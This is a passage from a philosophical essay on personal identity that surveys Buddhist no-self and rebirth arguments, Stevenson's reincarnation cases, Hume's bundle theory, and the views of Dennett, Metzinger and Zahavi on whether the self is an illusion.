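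Galen Strawson, another British philosopher, deals with the gaps by letting the experiencer end at each one. In *The Self* (1997) and *Selves* (2009) he argues that we can think of a subject of experience as lasting exactly as long as one unbroken experience. He thinks this is usually very short, perhaps a few seconds, because his own thinking seems to keep stopping and starting afresh when he attends to it. A human life then contains many subjects, one after another, like pearls on a string. The human being lasts the whole life, and "I" can refer either to the human being or to the subject of the moment.

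Sleep is no problem for Strawson, because on his view no experiencer has to last through it. But his view also implies that the subject who is anxious about tomorrow's operation will not be there to feel it. He and Dainton disagree partly about whether waking experience really has so many breaks, and it is hard to see how introspection could settle that, because nobody experiences the gaps. They also disagree about whether an experiencer can exist while it isn't experiencing anything. If it can, the same experiencer might last through a whole day, even one with many breaks in experience.

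On Strawson's view, no experiencer lasts through even one life, so one could exist in two lives only if a single unbroken experience somehow ran from the first into the second. Thomas Clark's idea that experience continues after a death without a felt gap would not meet that condition. The dying man notices no gap before the new consciousness begins, but his last experience doesn't flow into its first one, just as the last note of a concert in Oslo doesn't flow into the first note of a concert in Lima.

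## What did Buddhist philosophers deny about the self, and how did they explain rebirth?

Buddhist philosophers have denied for more than two thousand years that anyone has a lasting self, but nearly all of them have held that death leads to another birth. Their critics, some of them Buddhists, have asked how both can be true. If nothing in you lasts even from one day to the next, it is hard to see what could continue from one life to another, or why anyone should suffer for what someone else did in an earlier life.

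Buddhist texts divide a person into five kinds of element, called aggregates. When the girl in our example burns her hand on the stove, the hand and its nerves belong to the aggregate of body. The painfulness of the burn is feeling, which covers only whether an experience is pleasant, unpleasant or neither. Recognising the thing she touched as a hot stove is perception. Her impulse to pull away belongs to the volitions, along with her habits and intentions, and her awareness of the heat is consciousness. Each aggregate is itself a changing collection, and the list includes no self that owns them.

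In the *Discourse on the Not-Self Characteristic*, which Buddhist tradition counts as his second sermon, the Buddha gives two arguments that none of the five aggregates is the self, applying them to each in turn. The first is that you don't control them. If your body were your self, you could decide how it should be, and it would not fall ill against your will. But you can't cure a fever by deciding not to have one, and you have no more power to decide what will hurt or what you will suddenly want. The second is that none of the five lasts. Whatever doesn't last sooner or later brings dissatisfaction, so it makes no sense to regard it as your self.

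We do control some things, however. When a smoker throws away her cigarettes, she seems to be in charge of her craving, and we infer that someone is in charge. The philosopher Mark Siderits replies that different elements can play this role at different times. Today her wish to stay healthy overrules the craving, and next week some other desire may overrule that wish, so control doesn't require the same controller every time. Still, the Buddha's arguments show at most that none of the five aggregates is a self. Someone who believes in souls could agree and say that the soul is a sixth thing.

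### The king's chariot

*The Questions of King Milinda*, a dialogue from around the beginning of the Christian era (abridged in Mendis 1993), gives the best-known Buddhist account of why we still talk about people. Scholars identify Milinda with Menander, a Greek king who ruled in the north-west of the Indian subcontinent in the second century BC. The monk who answers his questions, Nāgasena, is probably fictional.

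Nāgasena says that his name is only a designation, and that no person can be found behind it. The king objects that nobody would then do good or evil, and killing Nāgasena would not be murder. He asks whether Nāgasena is the hair on his head, his nails, his teeth, or any of some thirty parts of the body. Then he asks whether Nāgasena is one of the five aggregates, all of them together, or something apart from them. Nāgasena answers no every time, and the king accuses him of lying.

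Nāgasena asks the king how he travelled there, and the king says he came in a chariot. Nāgasena then asks whether the chariot is the pole, the axle, the wheels, all the parts together, or something apart from them. The king, too, has to answer no every time. He defends himself by saying that "chariot" exists as a designation because of its parts, and Nāgasena says that his own name works in the same way. The king can deny that the chariot is all its parts together because the same parts lying in a heap would not be a chariot. Nāgasena quotes a verse by the nun Vajirā in which people use the word "chariot" when the parts are "rightly set".

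Later Buddhists put this in terms of two kinds of truth, conventional and ultimate. In his *Treasury of the Abhidharma*, a summary of the Buddhist analysis of experience into elements, the Indian philosopher Vasubandhu (fourth or fifth century) says that something is only conventionally real if your idea of it no longer applies once you have broken it up, either physically or in thought. If you smash a pot, you no longer have a pot. You can't smash water, but if you separate its colour, taste and wetness in thought, you are no longer thinking of water. Something is ultimately real if your idea of it still applies after this analysis, as Vasubandhu thought the idea of colour does. Chariots and persons are only conventionally real by this test. It is still conventionally true that the king came by chariot, and false that he walked.

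One weakness in comparing a person to a chariot is that a chariot doesn't feel anything. You could accept everything Nāgasena says about chariots and still insist that a burn must hurt *someone*. Milinda comes close to this objection in another conversation, when he suggests that a soul inside the body sees through the eyes and hears through the ears, just as he and Nāgasena can look out of any window of the palace. Nāgasena replies that such a soul should also be able to see through the ears, and should see better with the eyes removed, as the two of them would see better with the windows taken out. On his account, an eye and a visible thing give rise to visual consciousness, together with feeling, perception and volition, and there is no experiencer in addition to these.

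His argument works against a little observer who uses the senses as openings, but not against an experiencer that needs working eyes to see, which is the kind most believers in souls have in mind. It also doesn't work against the view that the experiencer is a human animal.

### What we would need a self to explain

Vasubandhu's own argument, in the final chapter of his commentary on the *Treasury*, is more general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vasubandhu* sets it out. He says we know what exists either by perception or by inference. We perceive sights, sounds, smells, tastes, things we touch, mental objects such as ideas, and the mind itself. We can't perceive the faculty of sight, but we can infer it, because when a blind man and a sighted man face the same object in the same light, only the sighted man sees it. We don't perceive a self, and Vasubandhu thinks nothing we do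 perceive gives us a reason to infer one.

Many of Vasubandhu's Hindu opponents believed in an independent self that controls the mind. He asks them why, in that case, thoughts arise in such disorder, and why a meditator can't keep her attention on one thing for as long as she likes. On his account, when you do something on purpose, a recollection leads to an interest, the interest to deliberation, and the deliberation to effort and then movement. "So what does the self do here?" he asks. He thinks we imagine a self much as we mistake a line of ants for a brown stripe on the ground.

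This is an argument from lack of evidence, much like Parfit's reason for rejecting Cartesian Egos. It fails if there is something that only a lasting self or person could explain, and Vasubandhu's opponents thought there was.

One group of Buddhists, the Personalists (Pudgalavādins), agreed that nobody has an eternal self but thought that a person was more than a name for the aggregates. In one sermon the Buddha describes the aggregates as a burden and the person as the one who carries it, and the Personalists thought that something must carry it from life to life. They held that the person is neither the same as the aggregates nor different from them, and compared the two to fire and its fuel. They argued that fire isn't the same thing as its fuel, because then the burner and what it burns would be one thing, but that it isn't separate from the fuel either, because then it could burn without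 any.

Vasubandhu asks what they mean by the fuel. If they mean the unlit log, then the fire is a different thing that comes later and that the log helped to cause. If they mean everything in the burning log except the heat, then the fire and the fuel exist at the same time, but they are still different, because the fire is heat and the fuel isn't. He asks a similar question about the claim that the person "depends on" the aggregates. It could mean that we form the idea of a person by thinking of the aggregates, as we form the idea of milk from a colour, a smell and a taste, in which case "person" is only a name for the aggregates. Or it could mean that the aggregates cause the person, in which case the person must change whenever they do, and so can't be what stays the same while they change.

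The Personalists answered that the relation between the person and the aggregates cannot be put into words. Vasubandhu thought this did not help them, since they also claimed that we perceive the person. He argued that if we could perceive something without being able to say whether it was distinct from the sights and sounds we perceive, we could no longer rely on perception to tell us what exists.

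His argument is less decisive than it looks. Parfit thought that persons, like statues, are distinct from what they consist of but don't exist separately from it, and this view isn't obviously muddled. But the Personalists also wanted the person to have causal powers of its own, which Parfit's persons lack, and it is harder to see how something made up only of the aggregates could have them.

Nyāya, a Hindu school known for its work on logic, argued that memory requires a single lasting knower. If you remember how good a mango tasted last summer, you must be the one who tasted it, because nobody can remember what someone else tasted. But if a mind is just a series of momentary events, the remembering is as distinct from the tasting as one person is from another.

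Vasubandhu replies that you remember the taste and your neighbour doesn't because only your present aggregates are the causal result of the aggregates that tasted it. Nyāya philosophers answered that a causal link isn't enough, because a teacher's thoughts cause some of her pupil's thoughts, and the pupil doesn't remember the teacher's childhood. Parfit faced the same problem when he defined quasi-memory, and had to add that the cause must be of the right kind. A Buddhist can say that the pupil only hears words, whereas a memory runs through one unbroken series of mind and body. This seems a fair reply, provided we can pick out the series without first saying whose it is.

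In *Selfless Minds* (2023), Monima Chadha reads Vasubandhu as holding that our sense of being a self is an illusion. She also uses recent research on memory to offer her own reply to Nyāya on behalf of his tradition. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews says this reply fits the Buddhist position that our lives as we know them are actively constructed rather than passively perceived. If memories are constructed too, the thought "I tasted it" could be part of what the mind constructs and would not show that a single thing was present on both occasions.

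### Are there people at all?

Parfit quoted Vasubandhu as having reached conclusions like his own many centuries earlier. On the most common reading, Vasubandhu rejects selves but keeps persons as a convenient way of talking about a series of aggregates. Hidalgo (2021) calls this view Buddhist Reductionism. It holds that persons are conventionally real, although a description of what the world is ultimately like would not mention them. Chadha thinks that Vasubandhu was an eliminativist who denied that either selves or persons exist. In *Eliminating Selves and Persons* (2021), she asks how far we would then have to change or give up practices such as praise, blame and compensation.

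Her evidence includes Vasubandhu's attack on the Personalists. The reviewer in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objects that this is inconclusive, because the Personalists' person had causal powers and did not depend on convention, so Vasubandhu could reject it and still accept a conventional person. His remarks on the word "I" support the reviewer. When you say "I am pale", you mean only that your body is pale, and Vasubandhu suggests that we can use "I" just as loosely for the whole series, which makes it accurate to say that I experience the results of my actions. But he also holds that mere concepts have no effects, which suggests that a conventional person never really does anything.

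One side says that persons exist, but only in a manner of speaking, and the other says that persons don't exist, although we speak as if they did. Much of this disagreement is about wording, but it becomes substantive if we conclude, as an eliminativist might, that nobody should ever be blamed.

Candrakīrti, a seventh-century philosopher of the Madhyamaka or "Middle Way" school, rejected both positions. In his *Introduction to the Middle Way* he looks for the chariot more thoroughly than Nāgasena had. The chariot isn't the same as its parts or different from them. It doesn't possess them, it isn't in them, and they aren't in it. It isn't the collection of parts or their shape either. We fail to find a person in the same way. Reductionists accept this and conclude that there are really only the aggregates, but Candrakīrti thinks we would fail to find those too. A wheel is related to its rim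 and spokes as the chariot is to its wheels, and a feeling can't exist without its causes and the consciousness that accompanies it. He also argues that if your self were the aggregates, you would have as many selves as there are aggregates.

Candrakīrti still accepts that there are people. By the ordinary standards we use to settle such things, it is true that the king came by chariot and that Nāgasena is a monk. Candrakīrti denies that there is a deeper level at which the monk's feelings are real and the monk isn't. Vasubandhu's school would reply that we can't construct things unless there is something to construct them from. A stripe on the ground may be nothing but ants, but if the ants are also nothing but something else, and so on forever, it is hard to understand why there even seems to be a stripe. Candrakīrti thinks our concepts work perfectly well without a bottom level. Their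 disagreement is about everything that exists, not just persons, so an argument about persons is unlikely to settle it.

### One lamp lit from another

Milinda asks Nāgasena whether someone who is reborn is the same as the one who died or another. Nāgasena answers, "Neither the same nor another." He is comparing an earlier stage of a life, or series of lives, with a later one, whereas the Personalists used a similar formula to compare a person with the aggregates.

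Nāgasena begins with growing up. The king thinks he is not the same as the baby who once lay on his back. In that case, Nāgasena says, the king never had a mother, and nobody ever learns a craft, because one person trains and another becomes skilled. When the authorities cut off a criminal's hands, they are punishing someone who didn't commit the crime. But the baby and the king aren't simply the same either. If a lamp burns all night, its flame before dawn is not the flame that was there in the evening, yet only one lamp has been burning. Milk turns into curds, then butter, then ghee, and although the ghee comes from the milk, nobody would call it milk.

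Nāgasena compares rebirth to lighting one lamp from another. In the passage, which Kelly translates in *Questions on Distinguishing Characteristics*, he asks whether anything passes from the first lamp to the second. Nothing does, but the second flame burns because of the first. In the same way, he says, there is rebirth although nothing transmigrates. He adds that when the king learned a verse from his teacher as a boy, the verse did not leave the teacher.

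These comparisons help to explain how a death could lead to a birth without a soul that moves from one life to the next, but they don't show that the new being is the one who died. A boy who learns a verse does not become his teacher, and lighting a second lamp leaves two lamps. Nāgasena says that the stages of growing up form a unity because they depend on one body. Death ends that unity, so he can appeal only to the causal connection between lives.

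Buddhists disagreed about how one life connects to the next. In the dialogue, rebirth in a remote heaven takes no longer than rebirth in nearby Kashmir, just as the king can think of his distant birthplace as quickly as he can think of Kashmir. Vasubandhu instead defended an intermediate state, in which a subtle set of aggregates spans the time and distance between lives. He and his critic Saṅghabhadra discussed how a sentient being survives through the stages of life, dying, the afterlife and reincarnation (Brewster 2021, *Vasubandhu & Saṅghabhadra on the Life of a Sentient Being*).

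Advanced meditation raised a similar problem within a single life. Buddhists believed that some meditators reach a state without any sensory or mental awareness. But they also held that each moment of consciousness needs an earlier one to cause it, so it was unclear how these meditators could become conscious again. The Yogācāra school, which Vasubandhu is said to have joined later, answered that a "store consciousness" continues unnoticed. This explains continuity in much the same way as Dainton's capacities for experience, which he uses to explain how an experiencer persists through dreamless sleep. Other Buddhists suspected that the store consciousness was a self under another name. Its defenders replied that it changes from moment to moment, like everything else in the mind.

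On the Buddhist account, the girl with the burnt hand would not be your next life. We supposed that nothing you did affected her birth, so a Buddhist would say she comes from somebody else's series of lives. Your next life would be a different child, who also remembers nothing of you but was born as a result of what you did.

### Whose deeds are they?

Nāgasena tells King Milinda that one mind and body performs a deed, and that because of this deed another mind and body is born. Milinda asks whether the wrongdoer then escapes the consequences. Nāgasena compares him to a man who steals mangoes and argues that the owner planted different mangoes from the ones on the tree. The king agrees that the thief deserves punishment, because the mangoes he stole came from the ones the owner planted.

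This shows that something can belong to you because of its causal history, but not that guilt can pass along in the same way. Children come from their parents, and we don't imprison them for their parents' crimes. If the reborn being is to inherit your deeds, it must be connected to you more closely than a child is to its parents.

According to Vasubandhu, when you do something, you change your own later aggregates rather than leaving a mark on an eternal soul. The change leads to its result through many intermediate steps, as a seed leads to a fruit by way of a sprout, a stem and a flower. Earlier Buddhists had worried about how a victim's death could affect the man who stabbed him days before, and had posited an invisible physical link. Vasubandhu appears to favour a simpler view, that the death affects the killer through his own experience. If he reads in the newspaper that the man he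 stabbed has died, what he now believes about himself affects him more than the intention alone would have.

Suppose a child is frightened and unhappy because cruel acts in an earlier life changed the mind that led to hers. She remembers nothing of those acts. Locke asked how punishing someone for actions she can't remember would differ from her "being created miserable" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics*). A Buddhist can reply that Locke is thinking of a judge, and karma involves no judge. If you smoked in your twenties and have since forgotten it, you may still get lung cancer, and it would be silly to call the cancer unfair.

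The reply is a good one, but it removes part of what made karma attractive, the idea that people get what they deserve. If karma works like smoking, the child doesn't deserve her misery any more than a patient deserves cancer. "You will reap what you sow" can still be true as shorthand for your actions having results later in the same series. If you ask whether *you* will be the one who suffers, Vasubandhu's answer is about as unsatisfying as Parfit's answer to the patient in the middle of the Combined Spectrum. Buddhists don't generally think the links between lives are lost, though. According to tradition, the Buddha remembered his earlier lives on the night of his awakening.

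### The bracelet and the megalith

If ordinary people remembered earlier lives, we might be able to check those memories. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines a Japanese woman who seems to remember living as a Celtic hunter and warrior in the Bronze Age. She says she buried a bronze bracelet shaped like two fighting dragons beside a particular megalith, just before the battle in which she was killed. Archaeologists dig there and find the bracelet in earth that nobody has disturbed for at least 2,000 years. They also verify many of her other claims.

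Parfit thinks that many cases like this might give us reason to believe that something purely mental had carried the memories, since no brain lasted from the Bronze Age until now. That something could be a Cartesian Ego, and we might reasonably conclude that each of us is one. He adds that the woman's memories alone would not show that an Ego's existence has to be all or nothing.

The blog post *Is non reductionism about identity* (2007) argues that even apparent reincarnation would not reveal a further fact about who is who. Suppose your ego is the same as that of a woman who lived a thousand years ago. According to the post, it is the same because you have her memories and would have had different ones if she had lived differently. That is just psychological continuity with an unusual cause. Swinburne would disagree about what makes the ego the same, but the evidence couldn't settle the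 dispute. We would find the same evidence if, as Kant imagined, a series of substances had each passed its memories to the next.

Apparent memories of past lives could also have explanations that don't involve anyone's survival. Dranseika, in *Memory as evidence of personal identity*, mentions telepathy, clairvoyance and spirits. He also cites the philosopher Steven Hales, who suggests that mischievous extraterrestrials might have surgically implanted the memories. Hales thinks even this is a better hypothesis than reincarnation, because it is consistent with our best theories of mind and physics and we could in principle test it.

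### Children who talk about another life

Ian Stevenson, a psychiatrist at the University of Virginia, spent decades collecting cases of children who seemed to remember past lives. His colleague Jim Tucker says that Stevenson went to Ceylon for a week after hearing of one or two cases there, and saw seven. In 1966 Stevenson published *Twenty Cases Suggestive of Reincarnation*, whose title Tucker sees as a sign of his caution. Typically, a child starts to talk about another life between the ages of two and four, and often that life ended violently. *Impact of children's purported past life memories* (Pehlivanova, 2024) reports that most children stop talking about it by the age of six or seven, and that the memories tend to fade.

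One of Stevenson's better cases concerns Kumkum Verma, a girl from an Indian village. Psi Encyclopedia's *Past Life Memories Research*, an article from an organisation devoted to psychical research, reports that at three and a half she began to say she had lived in Darbhanga, a city of 200,000 people 25 miles away. She named the artisans' district where she had lived, and said she had kept a sword by her cot and fed milk to a pet snake. Stevenson obtained a copy of her aunt's notes, which recorded eighteen of her statements. He concluded that they fitted a woman who had died some years before Kumkum was born.

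Stevenson also collected more than two hundred cases in which a child had a birthmark or birth defect that seemed to match a wound on the dead person. In eighteen of them, the child had two marks corresponding to a bullet's entry and exit wounds. Where he could, he checked the wounds against medical or autopsy records. But in a large majority of these cases, the child's family already knew, or knew of, the dead person. The article acknowledges that the parents may have seen the mark and then taught the child, perhaps unintentionally, whose life to remember.

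The main difficulty with Stevenson's work is that in most cases the two families had met and compared stories before he arrived, and by then nobody could be sure what the child had said beforehand. Cases are also most common in places where people already believe in reincarnation, and parents there are more likely to encourage a child who says something odd about another house or mother. A survey in northern India found about two cases per thousand people, which in a region of many millions is enough for many matches to be coincidental.

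Written records don't always help as much as they seem to. In Lebanon, Stevenson wrote down what a boy called Imad Elawar had said before anyone had looked for the dead man. The family thought Imad was claiming to have been Mahmoud Bouhamzy, who had a wife called Jamileh and had died after a truck ran over him, but this Mahmoud turned out to be alive. Stevenson decided that the statements fitted a relative of Mahmoud's who had lived with a woman called Jamileh and died of tuberculosis. The philosopher Leonard Angel criticised the case in detail, arguing that if you may search for a match after hearing the statements, you will often find one.

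Other people have tried to repeat Stevenson's work. Mills (1989), in *A Replication Study*, spent five weeks investigating ten cases in northern India to see whether an independent researcher would reach similar conclusions. She did. None of the cases was proof, but she thought ordinary explanations did not adequately account for them. However, like Stevenson, she was at the University of Virginia, and she used his methods, so her study could not reveal a fault in them.

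Some sceptics cite a study by Maarten Peters of Maastricht University, described in Scientific American. He found that adults who had "remembered" past lives under hypnosis were more likely than others to misremember where they had learned something. That plausibly explains how someone could mistake a half-forgotten novel for a memory of ancient Egypt, but we can infer much less from it about three-year-olds who were never hypnotised.

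In *The phenomenon of claimed memories of previous lives*, Stevenson suggested that past lives might help to explain infant phobias, unusual play, birthmarks, differences in temperament soon after birth, and much else that genes and environment seemed to leave unexplained. But the lack of another explanation for a phobia is weak evidence for reincarnation, especially when nobody has any idea how a dead person's fear could reach a new brain. The few cases with early written records are interesting, but they are much weaker evidence than the bracelet under the megalith would be.

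### How people recognise the reborn

How convincing people find such evidence depends heavily on what they already believe. Dranseika gave Parfit's story to 300 people in Britain and the United States. About half suggested reincarnation as an explanation, and a quarter suggested that the woman might have made an educated guess. They rated how strongly the case supported reincarnation on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average was 3.99, almost exactly the midpoint. Those who believed in reincarnation averaged 5.38, while those who thought death was the end averaged 2.94. People who first considered alternatives such as telepathy were also less inclined to say that the woman was the same person as the warrior.

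Claire White, who studies the psychology of religion, has investigated which signs people rely on to recognise someone who has been reborn. She told participants a story about a village that has to decide which of several candidates is a dead person reborn, each of whom resembles the dead person in just one way. In *Establishing Personal Identity in Reincarnation* (2015), she reports that most participants accepted that reincarnation involves a new body, but they favoured candidates who had a similar physical mark, such as a mole, or who remembered an event from the dead person's life. Remembering seeing a shoe for the first time counted for more than knowing how to mend one. In *Cross-cultural similarities in reasoning about personal continuity in reincarnation* (2016), she reports the same pattern among Jains in South India, whose religion teaches reincarnation.

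Moles and memories of particular events are good clues to identity because few people share them. Using memories as clues therefore doesn't support the view that identity consists in memory, any more than using moles supports the view that it consists in having a mole. The Jains in White's study relied on both more when they were more distinctive. Dranseika found something similar when he asked 100 people how an impostor could best convince a tribe that he was its dead chief reborn. They thought a memory was much more convincing if it was detailed and few people knew about the event. It mattered less whether the impostor said "I personally remember this" or "I just know that this happened to me".

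White argues in *The Cognitive Foundations of Reincarnation* (2016) that people's ideas about who has been reborn often conflict with their religion's official teaching. One of her examples is the fourteenth Dalai Lama. When he was a small boy, the monks searching for the reborn thirteenth Dalai Lama tested whether he could pick out the dead man's belongings from other objects. The Religious Studies Project's *Theologically Incorrect* objects that White hasn't shown any conflict with Buddhist doctrine here. This seems right. Recognising the belongings would be evidence that the boy's mind had grown out of the old man's, and the monks didn't need to believe that a self had passed between them.

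## Is the sense of being a self an illusion?

Vasubandhu thought that we imagine a self much as we take a line of ants for a stripe on the ground. In the 1730s the Scottish philosopher David Hume reached a similar conclusion by trying to observe himself. Some philosophers of his time held that we are conscious of our self at every moment, and that a violent pain or passion makes us more aware of it. Hume reports in *Of personal identity*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, that whenever he looked inward he found some particular perception, of heat or cold, love or hatred, and never found himself without one. He concluded that people are "nothing but a bundle or collection of different perceptions".

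Anyone can repeat Hume's experiment and easily get his result, but it is harder to say what the result shows. You would find no owner if your experiences had none, but you would also find none if the owner were the one doing the looking, as a photographer is missing from the pictures she takes. And if you are a human animal, introspection is the wrong method, because you would find yourself by looking at your body, for example in a mirror.

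Hume thought his failure to find a self mattered because he believed that every genuine idea copies an earlier impression, meaning a vivid experience such as a sensation or an emotion. A self is supposed to stay the same throughout life, so the idea of one would have to copy an impression that also stays the same, and no impression does. Hume concluded that we have no idea of such a self, and that people who talk about one don't know what they mean. But we have ideas of plenty of things that nobody has experienced, such as the faculty of sight, which Vasubandhu was willing to infer. Someone who infers a self without claiming to perceive it can accept everything Hume observed.

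Hume also had only one mind to examine. He allows that another person may perceive "something simple and continu'd" within himself, and says he could not argue with such a person. Yet in the next paragraph he describes the rest of mankind as bundles of perceptions.

Hume also explains why we believe in a lasting self. He thinks the mind moves so easily along a series of related things that the series feels like one unchanging thing. When a noise keeps stopping and starting, we say it is the same noise, although the sounds are only alike. When a parish rebuilds a ruined brick church in stone, people call it the same church. Our perceptions also form such a series, because they cause one another and because memories resemble what they are memories of, and we invent a soul or self to justify the feeling that they are one thing. Hume isn't denying that there are people. He compares a mind to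 a republic, which can replace all its members and even its laws and still be the same republic.

Hume soon became dissatisfied with his bundle theory. In the Appendix to the *Treatise*, published with a later volume in 1740, he admits that he is lost in a "labyrinth". He still thinks that a creature simpler than an oyster, with a single perception of thirst, would contain nothing but the thirst, and that adding more perceptions would not add a self. But if perceptions are all separate things and we never observe a real connection between them, he cannot say what makes them one mind. He says the difficulty would disappear if perceptions belonged to something simple or if we could perceive a real connection between them, but he believes neither. A bundle theory has to explain why the taste of your tea is bundled with the warmth of your cup and not with a stranger's toothache.

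### What the word "illusion" could mean

The claim that the self is an illusion can mean two very different things. It can mean that there is no self, just as there is no water when a traveller in a desert mistakes hot air for it. Or it can mean that the self exists but is not as it seems, like a straight stick that looks bent when half under water. People who say the self is an illusion often don't say which they mean.

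The philosopher Miri Albahari argues that the self is an illusion. As Zahavi (2011) explains her view in *The Experiential Self*, a self would be a unified, unbroken subject that owns experiences, thinks thoughts, performs actions and exists independently of them all. She thinks the self is illusory because nothing has this independence. We feel as if a self were there first and then had the thoughts, but she thinks the thoughts and feelings help to produce the sense of self. Yet she accepts that consciousness is unified and unbroken, and attributes these features to witness-consciousness, a bare awareness in which experiences appear, which many believers in a self would welcome.

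Daniel Dennett thinks the self is a useful fiction, like the Equator. Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher, thinks it is what a certain model in the brain depicts when the brain cannot recognise the model as a model. Neither view compares the self to a mirage or a bent stick.

### Dennett and the centre of gravity

Dennett (1992), in *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity*, compares the self to a centre of gravity. A chair falls if you tip it until its centre of gravity is no longer above its base. Yet the centre of gravity has only a position, with no mass or colour, and you would learn nothing by searching for it with a microscope. If you stick chewing gum on the handle of a jug, the jug's centre of gravity moves at once, without passing through the points in between. Dennett imagines a machine whose centre of gravity always coincides with one iron atom in the crankshaft. It would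 still be a mistake to think that the centre of gravity was that atom, and he thinks looking for the self in the brain is the same sort of mistake.

Dennett thinks the self is a kind of fictional character, which he calls a centre of narrative gravity. The easiest way to make sense of the many things a person says and does is to treat them as the doings of a single character, and we do this for ourselves as well as for others. As with other fictional characters, some questions about the self have no answer. Sherlock Holmes presumably had two nostrils, but there is no answer to whether he had a mole on his left shoulder blade. A novelist could settle the matter in a new book, and Dennett thinks we settle questions about ourselves in a similar way, by going back over our past and retelling it.

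Melville made up Ishmael, but Dennett argues that a life story can have a main character without a self to make it up. He imagines a computer that writes novels but isn't conscious. It prints the life story of someone called Gilbert. Dennett then gives the computer wheels and a camera, and the story begins to match what happens to the machine. If you hit it with a baseball bat, Gilbert soon reports that someone who looks like you has hit him with a bat. Dennett thinks that our brains produce our autobiographies in the same way, without knowing what they are doing.

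Dennett finds support in the way some split-brain patients pass clues from one hemisphere to the other when they have to name an object in the left hand. Pain signals, unlike ordinary touch, reach both hemispheres, so a patient holding a pencil may press its point into his palm. The speaking hemisphere then receives the signal that the object is sharp and starts to guess. Following the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga, Dennett suspects that ordinary minds are also collections of partly independent systems, which cooperate well enough for one story to describe them all. When one story describes them badly, as in some people with multiple personalities, he is willing to say that one body has two selves, meaning only that two characters make better sense of the behaviour than one.

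Dennett (2016), in *Artifactual selves*, insists that a fiction of this kind is an abstraction, like dollars or software, and not an illusion. This is reasonable for the character in the story, but Gilbert's case is a problem for anyone who wants the theory to cover experience too. When you hit the robot, it adds to its story that Gilbert was hurt, although there is no pain. When somebody hits you, your story also includes your being hurt, but this time there is pain. Dennett's analogy explains who the story is about, but that explanation would work equally well if nobody ever felt anything, so it doesn't tell us whether the pain has an experiencer.

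### Metzinger and the model that looks like a self

Metzinger's central claim in *Précis* (2005) is that no selves exist. He accepts that organisms exist and that some of them contain a model of themselves, but he denies that either the organism or the model is a self. *Empirical perspectives from the self-model theory of subjectivity* (Metzinger, 2008) explains how such a model could produce the sense of being a self.

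To control a body, a brain needs a picture of where the limbs are, how the body is moving and what state it is in. Phantom limbs show that this picture can differ from the body. The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran treated a man called Philip, who had lost his left arm but felt that it was still there and paralysed. Ramachandran put an upright mirror in a box, so that the reflection of Philip's right hand appeared where his left would have been. When Philip moved his right hand and watched the mirror, the phantom seemed to move as well. Another patient, AZ, felt phantom limbs although she had been born without the real ones.

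The brain also models the room, the street and other people, so Metzinger has to explain why the self-model is at the centre of experience. His answer is that only the self-model gets a constant supply of signals from inside the body, which he calls the one perceptual object "from which the brain can never run away". Signals about balance, heartbeat, gut feelings and the chemistry behind our moods keep arriving whatever we look at.

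So far this is only a system with a map of itself, and a system could have that without feeling like anyone. The decisive step is what Metzinger calls transparency. When you look at a book, you don't notice the processes in your brain that depict it, and you seem to be in direct contact with the book. If you realised you were hallucinating the book, the depiction would become opaque, meaning that you would experience it *as* a depiction. Metzinger thinks that these processes run too fast for us to notice, and that we never evolved the ability to notice them because our ancestors needed to know that a wolf was nearby but not that their brains were representing one.

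The self-model is transparent in the same way. You experience being tired and holding a book, rather than a picture of an organism that is tired and holding a book. On Metzinger's view, the sense of self just is what it is like for a conscious system to have a self-model that it can't recognise as a model. Believing his theory doesn't make the self-model any less transparent, just as measuring the stick doesn't make it look straight.

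He predicts from this that if an organism could experience its whole self-model as a model, its feeling of selfhood would disappear. This is bolder than most claims about the self, though it would be hard to test. Lucid dreamers know that everything around them is a dream, yet they usually still feel like someone who is dreaming. Metzinger could answer that only their model of the world has become opaque, meaning that they experience it as a model. To test his prediction, it would then help to have a way of telling whether someone's self-model had become opaque without asking whether the person still felt like a self.

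The theory assumes that the system is already conscious. Metzinger says that if all the other conditions for experience hold, adding a transparent self-model produces a sense of self. He also describes a simpler kind of consciousness, in which a world is present but no self. So on his view, experience without any sense of self is possible in principle, whether or not anyone has had it.

### Who is being fooled?

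An old objection is that the claim that the self is an illusion refutes itself, because an illusion must deceive someone, and if there is no self, there is no one to deceive.

Metzinger partly agrees. In 2005 he wrote that we are systems that constantly confuse themselves with the content of their self-model, and that a selfless system can certainly misunderstand itself. In 2008 he called popular talk of a "self-illusion" a logical error, and asked, "Whose illusion could this be?" He argued that the basic feeling of selfhood is neither knowledge nor an illusion, because only something capable of knowledge can be mistaken, and the feeling arises before an organism has any beliefs that could be true or false.

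He concedes more than he has to. Someone might wrongly believe that a tiny man sits behind his eyes and works his limbs with levers, and we don't need the tiny man to explain who is making the mistake. In the same way, a human being can wrongly believe that she contains a lasting inner owner of her experiences. The one making that mistake is an animal, or a person in some other ordinary sense. The objection works only if whatever can be deceived must be a self in the strong sense that the sceptic denies, which is the point in dispute.

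The objection that an illusion needs someone to have it does more damage to the view that there are no experiencers than to weaker no-self views. Seeming to be a self is an experience, and if every experience must belong to someone, then someone exists whenever the illusion does. A defender of the no-bearer theory must reply, following Lichtenberg, that the illusion occurs as a thunderstorm does, without happening to anyone. This reply is consistent, but whether it is believable depends on whether experiences need owners, which the objection assumes without showing.

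### Zahavi's minimal self

Dan Zahavi, a Danish philosopher, thinks that Hume and Metzinger both looked for the wrong thing. Suppose that you see a green apple, then see a yellow lemon, and then remember the lemon. Between the first experience and the last, both the object and the kind of experience have changed. Zahavi thinks the two are still plainly less different from each other than your experience is from someone else's, because all three experiences are present to you in a way they are present to nobody else. He calls this constant feature for-me-ness and identifies the minimal self with it. On his view, the minimal self is the way all your experiences are given to you, rather than a soul that has them or the bundle of them.

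Zahavi and Kriegel (2015), in *For-Me-Ness*, say that there is no separate sensation of "me", alongside the taste of lemon and the smell of mint, that you could pick out by attending closely. This fits with Hume's failure to find himself. Instead, the lemon taste and the mint smell are each for me, and you notice this for-me-ness by noticing what stays the same when the tastes and smells change. They also compare ordinary sight with blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual part of the brain can respond to things they say they can't see. The same shape and colour may register in both cases, but they appear to someone only in ordinary sight.

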